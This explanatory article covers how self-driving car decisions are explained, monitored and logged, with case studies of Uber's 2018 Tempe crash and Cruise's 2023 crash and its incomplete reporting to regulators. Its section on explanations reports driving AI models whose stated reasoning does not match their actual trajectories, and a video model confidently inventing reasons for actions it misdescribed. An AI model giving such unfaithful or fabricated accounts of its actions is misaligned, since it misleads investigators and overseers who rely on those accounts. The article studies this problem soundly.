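# Explaining, monitoring and recording the decisions of self-driving cars

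## How an automated car decides, and what can be explained, monitored and recorded

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. The software takes in data from cameras, and usually also from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and many times a second it chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds. People rarely ask about most of these choices, but they do ask when the car brakes hard on an empty street or fails to brake for someone standing in the road. How well a choice can be explained depends on what the software computed, how much of that computation a person can read, and what the car recorded.

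Thousands of these cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China in 2025, more than twice as many as a year before, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. By the end of that year, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China and Amazon's Zoox in the United States were all running driverless services. The best-documented operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its service at 14 cities in early September 2026, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas the same week. Because Waymo is reluctant to give exact figures for its fleet, Herger relayed Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The minimum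 estimates for all areas with a figure add up to at least 3,600 or so. California state data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

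### Who is driving

People often confuse driver assistance with automated driving. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises, and the human remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS), when switched on, performs the whole driving task within set limits, without a human watching the road. The standards body SAE International ranks automation from level 0 to level 5, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the scale. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, drives itself inside a bounded area, and a level 5 car would do so anywhere.

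Level 3 is awkward because the human may look away but must take the wheel back on request. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which people reacted faster but took over worse with a four-second warning than with a seven-second one.

An ADS is called "the driver" because it performs the driving task, but the law has to hold a company or a person responsible, since software cannot be fined. Mercedes-Benz has announced that it will take legal responsibility for accidents that happen while its self-driving system is engaged, but in most cases responsibility is less clear. If the system was only assisting a human driver, an investigator explaining a crash must account for the human's attention as well as the software's output. The global regulations that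 a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance systems.

No ADS in service drives everywhere. Each is designed for a particular set of roads, weather, speeds and times, called its operational design domain. When it cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or the road ahead lies outside that domain, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, preferably out of the way of traffic (the UN texts of 2026 say "mitigated risk condition"). Operators also employ people in offices to provide remote assistance by answering queries from the car or suggesting a path. The ADS keeps driving, so this is different from steering the car by remote control, but a person who was not at the scene may still have contributed to a decision.

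### A person steps out from behind a van

Driving software conventionally has a modular design, in which separate stages (perception, prediction, planning and control) each pass a defined output to the next. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes the format of these outputs, so one can follow a single decision through its stages. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph past a delivery van parked at the kerb. A person steps out from behind the van, and the car brakes.

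Autoware keeps a grid map of the surroundings and marks blind spots on it, areas "where dynamic objects may jump out". The area behind the van is one of them, so the car has something to log before the person comes into view. Detection begins when the person's shoulder appears past the van's bumper. In Autoware's *reference implementation*, detection finds the position, orientation and velocity of moving objects in each frame. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, so that the shoulder and, a moment later, the whole person count as one object. If the detector's output suddenly stops, another component fills the gap using the tracker's output, so an entry in the object list is not always a new detection.

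Prediction then estimates where the object will go. In an older version of its message format, Autoware stores for each object an identifier, a probability that the object exists at all, a probability for each class it might belong to, its motion with the uncertainty of each measurement, its shape, and up to ten predicted paths, each with a confidence. A fraction of a second into the episode the log might therefore hold object 4127, existence 0.6, pedestrian 0.5, cyclist 0.3, with one path that ends at the kerb and another that crosses the lane. (The numbers are invented; the fields are real.)

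For the planning stage, Autoware's *Planning component design* includes a "run-out" module for this situation. The module compares the person's movement with the car's path and plans a stop before the point where they would meet. The result is a trajectory, a list of positions, speeds and accelerations that usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. A separate validator checks the trajectory before the control stage receives it. The control stage then calculates how hard to brake, and the log can hold both the command and the car's response.

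The planner also publishes something close to an explanation. Autoware's *Planning* provides for a "planning factor", a message that gives the reason a module stops, slows or turns the car. For the person behind the van, the message would contain the code "run-out", the stopping position, the distance to it, and a status that changes from approaching to stopped. This code reports a real cause, because a rule in the run-out module produced the stop. But the software reports only the reasons it was programmed to report. According to Autoware's *Planning factors*, the default software skips any module that it has no code for. That includes the module that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, which labels its factor UNKNOWN. An earlier module did send a code for the same behaviour for about three months, from November 2024 to January 2025. So, depending on the software version, a car may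 slow in traffic and export no reason for it.

If the car brakes too late, an engineer can check whether and when the person appeared in the object list, whether a predicted path crossed the lane, whether the planner commanded a stop, and whether the brakes responded. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of modular design. Finding the module doesn't explain why it failed, however. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 and accelerated. The speed on the car's display showed that the car had misread the sign, but not why the sticker made it read the 3 as an 8.

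### The same decision in a single network

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. For example, it takes camera frames that show a van and a shoulder and outputs a trajectory that slows the car down. The network doesn't have to form an object with an identifier, a class or a predicted path, and it has no run-out rule to attach a code to. Developers can still log the frames, the trajectory and every number inside the network, but the numbers inside the network aren't labeled.

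Developers accept this loss because dividing the system into modules creates other problems. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that an early mistake passes to every later stage, so errors accumulate. A perception module also processes objects that the planner does not need. Tesla switched to end-to-end driving for a different reason. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company had once worked on a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug" but found human values too hard to write down as code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The British company Wayve trains a single network for the entire task. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between safety and explainability, but they take the safety advantage of end-to-end driving from earlier literature and do not measure it.

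Most of the interesting designs lie between the two. Autoware 2.0, for example, lets users replace the rule-based planner with a learned one. The learned planner takes in the tracked objects before the prediction stage, so the log would still show the person behind the van as an object with an identifier. The validator also still runs, but the log would have no reason code from a run-out rule, because the learned planner replaces the modules that would have applied one.

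Waymo has gone further towards a single network and then added readable outputs back. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning) and which engineers can train as a whole. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in a structured form, which a separate onboard validation layer can use to check each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer non-negotiable and warns that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Whether it is right could determine whether the company's long head start is worth anything against newer rivals, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

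A readable output that developers add back is evidence of what the network had computed by that point, but it doesn't establish that the decision used it. If the planner draws on the embeddings as well as the object list, the list may correctly show the person behind the van even though the braking depended on something else in the embeddings.

### Explaining, monitoring and recording

People may call a car "transparent" because its decisions are explained, monitored or recorded. Explaining a decision means giving someone its cause in a form they can use. Monitoring means checking the system during the drive with a component that can warn, restrict or override it. Recording means keeping data for later. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a research review, separates monitoring from what it calls auxiliary explanations.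 The distinction is useful because a car can have any one of these three features without the others. For example, a monitor may reject a trajectory that would hit a pedestrian without having any information about why the planner proposed it, and a crash recorder may store speed and braking to the tenth of a second but nothing about pedestrians.

Even a complete record may not show why a car acted as it did. Suppose an end-to-end car begins to slow a second before the person comes into view, and its operator has kept every camera frame, the exact software and every output. An engineer can replay the episode and get the same braking each time. But the car may have slowed for the van's hazard lights, for a shadow on the road beneath it, for a speed bump further on, or because the human drivers in its training data tended to slow on similar streets. The replay is consistent with all four explanations.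 To choose between them, someone has to rerun the logged episode with a changed input, for instance with the hazard lights edited out, and see whether the braking changes too.

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by sounding convincing but being wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it, whether or not it is true. For example, "Slowing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van" is plausible. But if the car was already braking for the traffic ahead and would have done the same without the pedestrian, the explanation is unfaithful, even though it describes the scene accurately.

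Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel showed short driving clips to Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about video, and asked it why the car was acting as it was. When they asked why a car was turning left, though it was turning right, the model answered that the left turn avoided a collision with oncoming traffic. For a clip of a car driving through a red light, it answered that the light was turning green. This combination of a wrong action and a wrong explanation is the worst, since a listener gets no sign that anything needs correcting. The researchers used few clips and deliberately misleading questions, so the test does not give a failure rate. But it does show the weakness of having a separate model explain the driving. Video-LLaVA did not control the car, so even its correct answers were guesses about another system.

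Even when the same model states the reason and plans the path, the two can disagree. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested research models that write out their reasoning before producing a trajectory. One of them, Alpamayo-1.5, stated a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and its trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of them, slightly less than half. Some of the mismatch may come from the measure, since a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could still end up on the left. Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset, though agreement on direction is a modest test. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only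 minor differences in how well they planned. They suspect that the reasoning is a by-product of the plan and not its cause.

Waymo uses a vision-language model for rare and puzzling scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but describes such models as too slow for real-time control. In a car built this way, the component best able to explain decisions in words does not make real-time decisions, such as braking for a person behind a van.

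### Who asks, and what they need

What counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it and when. In 2021, Atakishiyev and colleagues divided the audience into four groups: road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and the executives of car companies. They did not include courts, even though a court can compel an answer. For the stop behind the van, the demands differ roughly as follows.

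| Who asks | The question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did we stop so hard, and is the car all right? | One short, true statement within a second or two |
| Engineer | Which stage was late, and would a given change fix it? | Timed outputs of every stage, and the exact software to replay them |
| Regulator | Would the rest of the fleet do the same? | Data on many similar events, and a history of software changes |
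| Crash investigator | What happened in what order, and what would have prevented it? | Matching records from the car, the remote staff and the street, which the operator has not picked over |
| Court | Whose act or failure caused the injury? | Evidence whose origin and completeness the other side can test |

These demands conflict. The engineer's data would be useless to the passenger, and the sentence given to the passenger is almost useless to the court unless someone can show that it accurately reflects how the car decided. The time available also ranges from fractions of a second for a warning to years for a lawsuit, by which time the fleet may be running quite different software.

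Researchers at ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich devised a case that would be especially hard to investigate and judge. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. In a survey of 296 people, 97 percent expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94 percent expected it to stop the car at the scene. The empty car is realistic, since Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel divide the questions in Molly's case by time. Before the impact, did the car keep to the speed limit, detect her and brake? At the impact, did it detect that it had hit a person and stop? Afterwards, did it call for help? They conclude that only an accurate history of the car's actions, each paired with an explanation,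 could help to establish the main cause. Most of their questions, though, need only a good recorder. The explanations would help with the remaining one, why the car failed to brake, but only if they were faithful. Plausible but false explanations could mislead the investigator, who would have no witness to contradict them.

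## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018: a decision reconstructed from logs

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with an automated car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with an automated driving system it was developing. Rafaela Vasquez, an ATG employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system had been in control for 19 minutes. The street was dry and lit, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

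The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages over the same accident. ATG, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the investigation's public docket, lists the three members of the group that examined the automation: an NTSB investigator, ATG's chief of staff and a senior adviser from Volvo.

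### What the car recorded

ATG's software was modular and logged the outputs of its stages with timestamps. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), arranges selected entries in a timeline, which the table below condenses. "Other" was the class for objects the software could not identify. A "static" path means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

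| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not on the car's path | Estimates the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later classes) | Static; not on the car's path | Starts a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not on the car's path | Drops the history after the change of class |
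| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | Drops the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not on the car's path | Drops the history again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly on the car's path | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
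| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully on its path | Finds the steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully on its path | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Switches off as Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | None; Vasquez brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor fault during the trip. But it never classified her as a pedestrian in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact.

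The system had planned a right turn at the next intersection, and 3.6 seconds before the impact it generated a plan to slow down for the turn. The car lost more than 5 mph before the impact, and someone who had only a record of its speed might conclude that it was braking for Herzberg. The system planned to slow down for her only in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not tell whether that slowdown had begun before Vasquez took the wheel.

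### Three rules in the software

The first rule was that whenever the system changed an object's class, it ignored the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already detected the object. The system normally predicted an object's path from that history and from the goal typical of its class. With only one position to go on, it usually predicted that the object would stay still, and it did not count a stationary object outside the car's path as an obstacle. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after most of the changes of class, the system predicted that she would stay where she was.

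Under the second rule, ATG's software assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Predicting a crossing in the middle of a block therefore depended on tracking history, which the first rule discarded. When Herzberg's classification briefly held, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system applied the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car.

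The NTSB gives slightly inconsistent accounts of how the crosswalk rule contributed to the crash. In one passage it says the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it treats classification as a separate difficulty that any automated system would face, and describes the rule as affecting only path prediction. The first would be a fault in perception and the second a fault in prediction. The log can't be used to tell which occurred, because it records the class "vehicle" without the reason for it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), which uses the crash as its motivating example, calls finding the root cause "far from trivial", even with the sequence of classes published.

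ATG had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported meeting jaywalkers. ATG also trained its operators on a closed course where motorized dummies moved into the road.

Under the third rule, which ATG called action suppression, the system held off braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. ATG explained that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked to its limit only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It was not designed to brake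 hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

According to the NTSB, the system did not alert Vasquez when suppression began. Its only alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the system alerted Vasquez when suppression began.

Action suppression probably affected how hard the car hit Herzberg more than whether it hit her. Under ATG's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to their maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. By rough arithmetic, braking within those limits from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Without the limits, the car could have slowed far more, since the Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

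The first two rules used up the time in which the system could have stopped within its limits. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, a correct prediction would have left just enough room. By the same rough arithmetic, which ignores any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 140 feet to stop and had nearly 160.

ATG later replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. That version kept an object's history when its class changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed braking. ATG reported that the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. The result is plausible, but ATG was testing its own fix. Because the new version also contained other changes, the simulation can't show how much each of the three rules contributed.

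The log did not record the decision to disable the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever ATG's system was driving. ATG and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo's module for these functions recorded nothing about them during the trip because they were inactive. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

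### Probable cause and criminal charge

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named none of these rules and attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

The evidence of distraction is strong. A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet recorded no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and the streaming provider's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

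Vasquez also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. The car's video shows the street as much darker than it was. It seems to support Vasquez because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

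The NTSB found that ATG contributed to the crash through inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. Its cameras could have caught Vasquez using her phone, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

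The NTSB does include the three software rules in its findings, as risks that ATG failed to manage. It reasoned that a system in development will make mistakes, so its safety depends on the other layers of protection around it. That is sensible, but the ranking of causes is still hard to defend. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the report correctly describes the loss of vigilance as inevitable and then "inexplicably" makes the operator the probable cause and Uber only a contributor. The NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Vasquez's lapse was as predictable as the software's mistakes, and ATG should have planned for both. In the ranking's favor, she broke a rule she knew, and her attention would probably have been enough to prevent the crash whatever the software did.

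Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the Maricopa prosecutors had worked with Uber before. In a letter of March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons, so it is unclear from the letter what weight the office gave to action suppression or to the missing second operator. Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and so avoided a possible precedent on civil liability, according to Fortune (2018). No court ever ruled on the software's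 part in the death, although a full technical account of it existed.

### What the reconstruction depended on

Investigators could follow the system's decisions because it gave objects names such as "bicycle" and recorded the time of every change. To interpret these entries, they also needed to know the software's rules. The entry "static", for example, resulted from missing data, but a reader who didn't know how the software treated reclassified objects could mistake it for an observation about Herzberg. ATG helped the NTSB understand the software, supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, provided a playback of what the sensors had registered.

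This gave Uber, whose conduct was in question, a large part in producing the evidence. The NTSB checked the car's logged motion against several seconds of data that Volvo's own modules had stored around the impact, and the two sources agreed. It had no second source for the classes and predicted paths that Uber's software had logged.

The account also changed during the investigation. In its preliminary report, as relayed by METRO Magazine, the NTSB said that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the operator. The final timeline puts the recognition at 1.2 seconds and includes an alert. The differences are small, but they show that a preliminary reading of a log can change even when the developer is cooperating.

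If the Volvo had run an end-to-end model, the log might still have shown its planned path bending right 1.5 seconds before impact. But the columns for the pedestrian's class and predicted path would be empty unless the developers had added those outputs. Action suppression would appear only if engineers had kept it as a separate rule outside the network.

The loss of tracking history would be the hardest of the three faults to find. A network that takes in a sequence of frames may also fail to connect a person's earlier positions with her present one, but there would be no change of class to show when this happened and no rule in the code to explain it. Investigators would have to replay the drive with altered inputs, for example with the bicycle removed or the earlier frames withheld. Probably only the developer would have the version of the network that was driving.

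## Cruise's San Francisco crash, 2023: a wrong onboard judgement and an incomplete report

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which probably could not have avoided her, ran over her and stopped. It then made its worst decision, setting off again with her underneath and dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

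General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. After California suspended its permit, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports together. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and Cruise blacked out much of the technical report. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology center, pointed to the redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The readable parts are enough to follow the car's decision, but not to check the thresholds behind it.

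### The first collision

The software detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her as she crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph without braking. The robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and then sped up slightly.

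Another 2.9 seconds passed before the robotaxi hit her. The Nissan carried her on its hood, then she tumbled to its roof and fell into the robotaxi's lane. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's software was losing track of her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then it had also registered an unknown object that it could not track accurately, and some occupied space ahead. The occupied space made it brake and steer right, but only a quarter of a second before contact. The car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

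Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. That conclusion seems fair for a driver who reacts once the Nissan has struck her, but it applies less to one who sees her standing in the next lane with a car approaching and slows down as a precaution. Exponent lists the software's failure to anticipate as a contributing factor, but it did not calculate how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had braked during the half second after she landed.

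### Why the car moved again

Cruise had written rules for how its cars should drive after a crash. The software estimated the severity of a collision, partly from the kind of object involved and which side of the car was hit, and then chose a manoeuvre. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose a milder response, the "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The aim was to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic, which is usually sensible because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard.

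The software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, and the lidar sensors used for tracking had only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The detections were inconsistent, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side collision.

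The software had stopped recognizing her as a pedestrian, but at this point it still responded as it would to a person, because its collision rules treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that covers pedestrians and cyclists. The harmful error was about position, unlike in Tempe, where changes in classification had led to wrong predictions.

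The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to be. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on after less than a tenth of a second. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed there despite wrongly detecting a side collision. Exponent nevertheless calls the false detection the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

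The car reached 7.7 mph during the pullover. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and made the left rear wheel rotate out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that the stop was good, because the car could otherwise have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

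Exponent's root cause is accurate but too narrow. The software had detected a collision and had to allow for the possibility that it had hit a person. The published account does not show that it had to locate that person before moving. Exponent itself observes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. A better estimate of the side of impact would have prevented this crash from getting worse, but the rule might have failed in another way the next time the software lost track of a pedestrian.

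### What Cruise knew, and what it told officials

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the robotaxi pulled over. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders spent much of the night trying to correct them.

Evidence of the dragging was already reaching Cruise. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging in one pane, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody knew it was ready, because the system sent no notice until it had processed all the other data from the car, at 6:28 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity had looked at data from the remote assistance center, and at 3:45 a.m. he posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car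 had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at meetings that began at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m.

Cruise decided not to correct what it had told the press, and its staff continued to tell reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

For officials, Cruise staff planned instead to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and answer questions. The agencies included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally and oversees recalls, and two state regulators, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Quinn Emanuel reconstructed how the 3 October briefings went.

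| Who | What Cruise showed that day | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video attempted, but it kept freezing; Cruise uploaded a copy at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; probably the full video, with connection problems | No |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered a video during the phone call | No |
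| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times without trouble | Yes, after the officials asked |

The last meeting shows that the video was good enough evidence. A fire official noticed the car stop and start again and asked about it, and two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed the movement. In the morning, though, disclosing that the car had dragged a person underneath it had depended on one engineer's home internet connection.

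Cruise's staff knew that they needed to explain the movement. According to notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel considered it the "biggest issue candidly". They still didn't mention it when the video froze. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise participants remembered playing the full video, and a forensic examination of the engineer's computer could not determine which account was correct. Quinn Emanuel called the dispute "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV in words about the dragging.

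It is harder to say whether anyone meant to hide it. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day if it were trying to conceal the contents from the DMV. But it also heard second-hand accounts that a participant in the DMV meeting had said Cruise was lucky the DMV hadn't asked. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators.

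### The written report

Cruise also had a legal duty to report the crash in writing. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). In 2023, a company had to report a crash that caused injury or property damage if an ADS had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. For a crash like this one, the first report was due within a day, with updates after 10 and 30 days.

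The form has fields for facts such as the time, the speed limit, the car's mileage and the version of its hardware and software. Cruise filled these in, and Exponent later cited the entries from the report. The form also has a narrative section, which must describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's narrative left out the pullover and the dragging.

The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. But before Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, he had sent the draft to two lawyers who had been at the meeting with NHTSA that morning and knew that the car had moved again. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and did not discuss adding the dragging. Some employees later argued that the form only had to notify NHTSA of the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the word "post-crash".

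NHTSA already had the full video for almost an hour when the report arrived. That makes it less likely that Cruise planned to hide the facts from the agency, but the report's narrative was still incomplete. A regulator with many crash reports to read relies on the text to decide which videos need a closer look.

In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated the same narrative and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news, and someone replied that there was none, meaning news of the woman's condition. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise had already lost its California permit when it filed the 30-day report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account. That report was the first to mention that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward".

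### Suspension, fines and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's investigation summary. Cruise assessed its own fix, as ATG had when it replayed the Tempe crash, and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

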